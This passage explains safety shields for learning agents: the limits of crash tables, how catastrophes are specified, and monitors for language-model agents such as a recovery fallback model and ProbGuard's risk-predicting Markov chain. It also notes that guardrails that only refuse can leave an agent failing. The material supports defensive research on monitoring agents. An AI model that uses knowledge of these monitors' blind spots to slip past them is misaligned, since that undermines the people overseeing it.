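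This is harder when outcomes are random. Near the wall, the drone crashes in 10% of slow flights and 40% of fast ones. If it nearly always flies slowly, its first crash will probably be in slow flight. A table that recorded every crash as a mistake would then block slow flight and leave only fast flight, which is more dangerous. A shield based on risk estimates needs more data, but it can distinguish a dangerous action from a safer one that happened to end in a crash.

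The table also works only if the agent returns to exactly the same states, which almost never happens in a continuous environment. A neural network could extend the table to similar states, but it might block safe actions or let the agent repeat a mistake.

### Which failures a shield can prevent

Even with this shield, someone has to define a catastrophe, and most definitions in the eight cases are simple, such as a collision or an empty battery. Krasowski and colleagues note that earlier work mostly covers keeping a system stable or reaching a goal without entering a forbidden area. Real traffic rules are more complicated. For example, a car has to wait at a red light but move off promptly afterwards. Designers also often exclude accidents that others cause and the system cannot prevent, so a car can satisfy its specification and still be in a crash.

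Researchers have begun to apply shields to agents built on language models, whose actions are pieces of text. Guardrails for such agents usually only block dangerous outputs, but an agent that refuses to steer a car towards safety can cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train a small language model to take over instead. The state is a text record of what the agent recently observed and did. In place of a transition model, they use a simulator that measures how far the agent is from failure. In a shopping task, for example, this margin is the budget minus the cart's total. The small model learns to estimate the smallest margin that the agent can still maintain, much like the clearance V that Fisac and colleagues computed for the quadrotor. The fallback is the action with the highest estimate. In a driving simulation, this fallback policy reached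 the goal safely in 77% of runs when it acted at every step, compared with 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. In the shopping task, it kept seven of eight carts within budget, as did GPT-4o. The method has no safety guarantee, and it often overestimated its ability to recover. It recognized only 56% of the driving actions from which its fallback would fail.

*ProbGuard* (2025) stays closer to the probabilistic shields. It groups situations into a limited number of symbolic states and learns a Markov chain, which models how likely the agent is to move between them. If the chain predicts a violation, the system can intervene before it happens. The predicted risk is based on the agent's usual behaviour, whereas r(s,a) assumes the safest choices. The system was tested on household-style embodied agents and autonomous driving, where a program can check whether a rule has been broken. The method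 of Pandya and colleagues similarly needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and they write that many tasks given to language-model agents don't yet have one.
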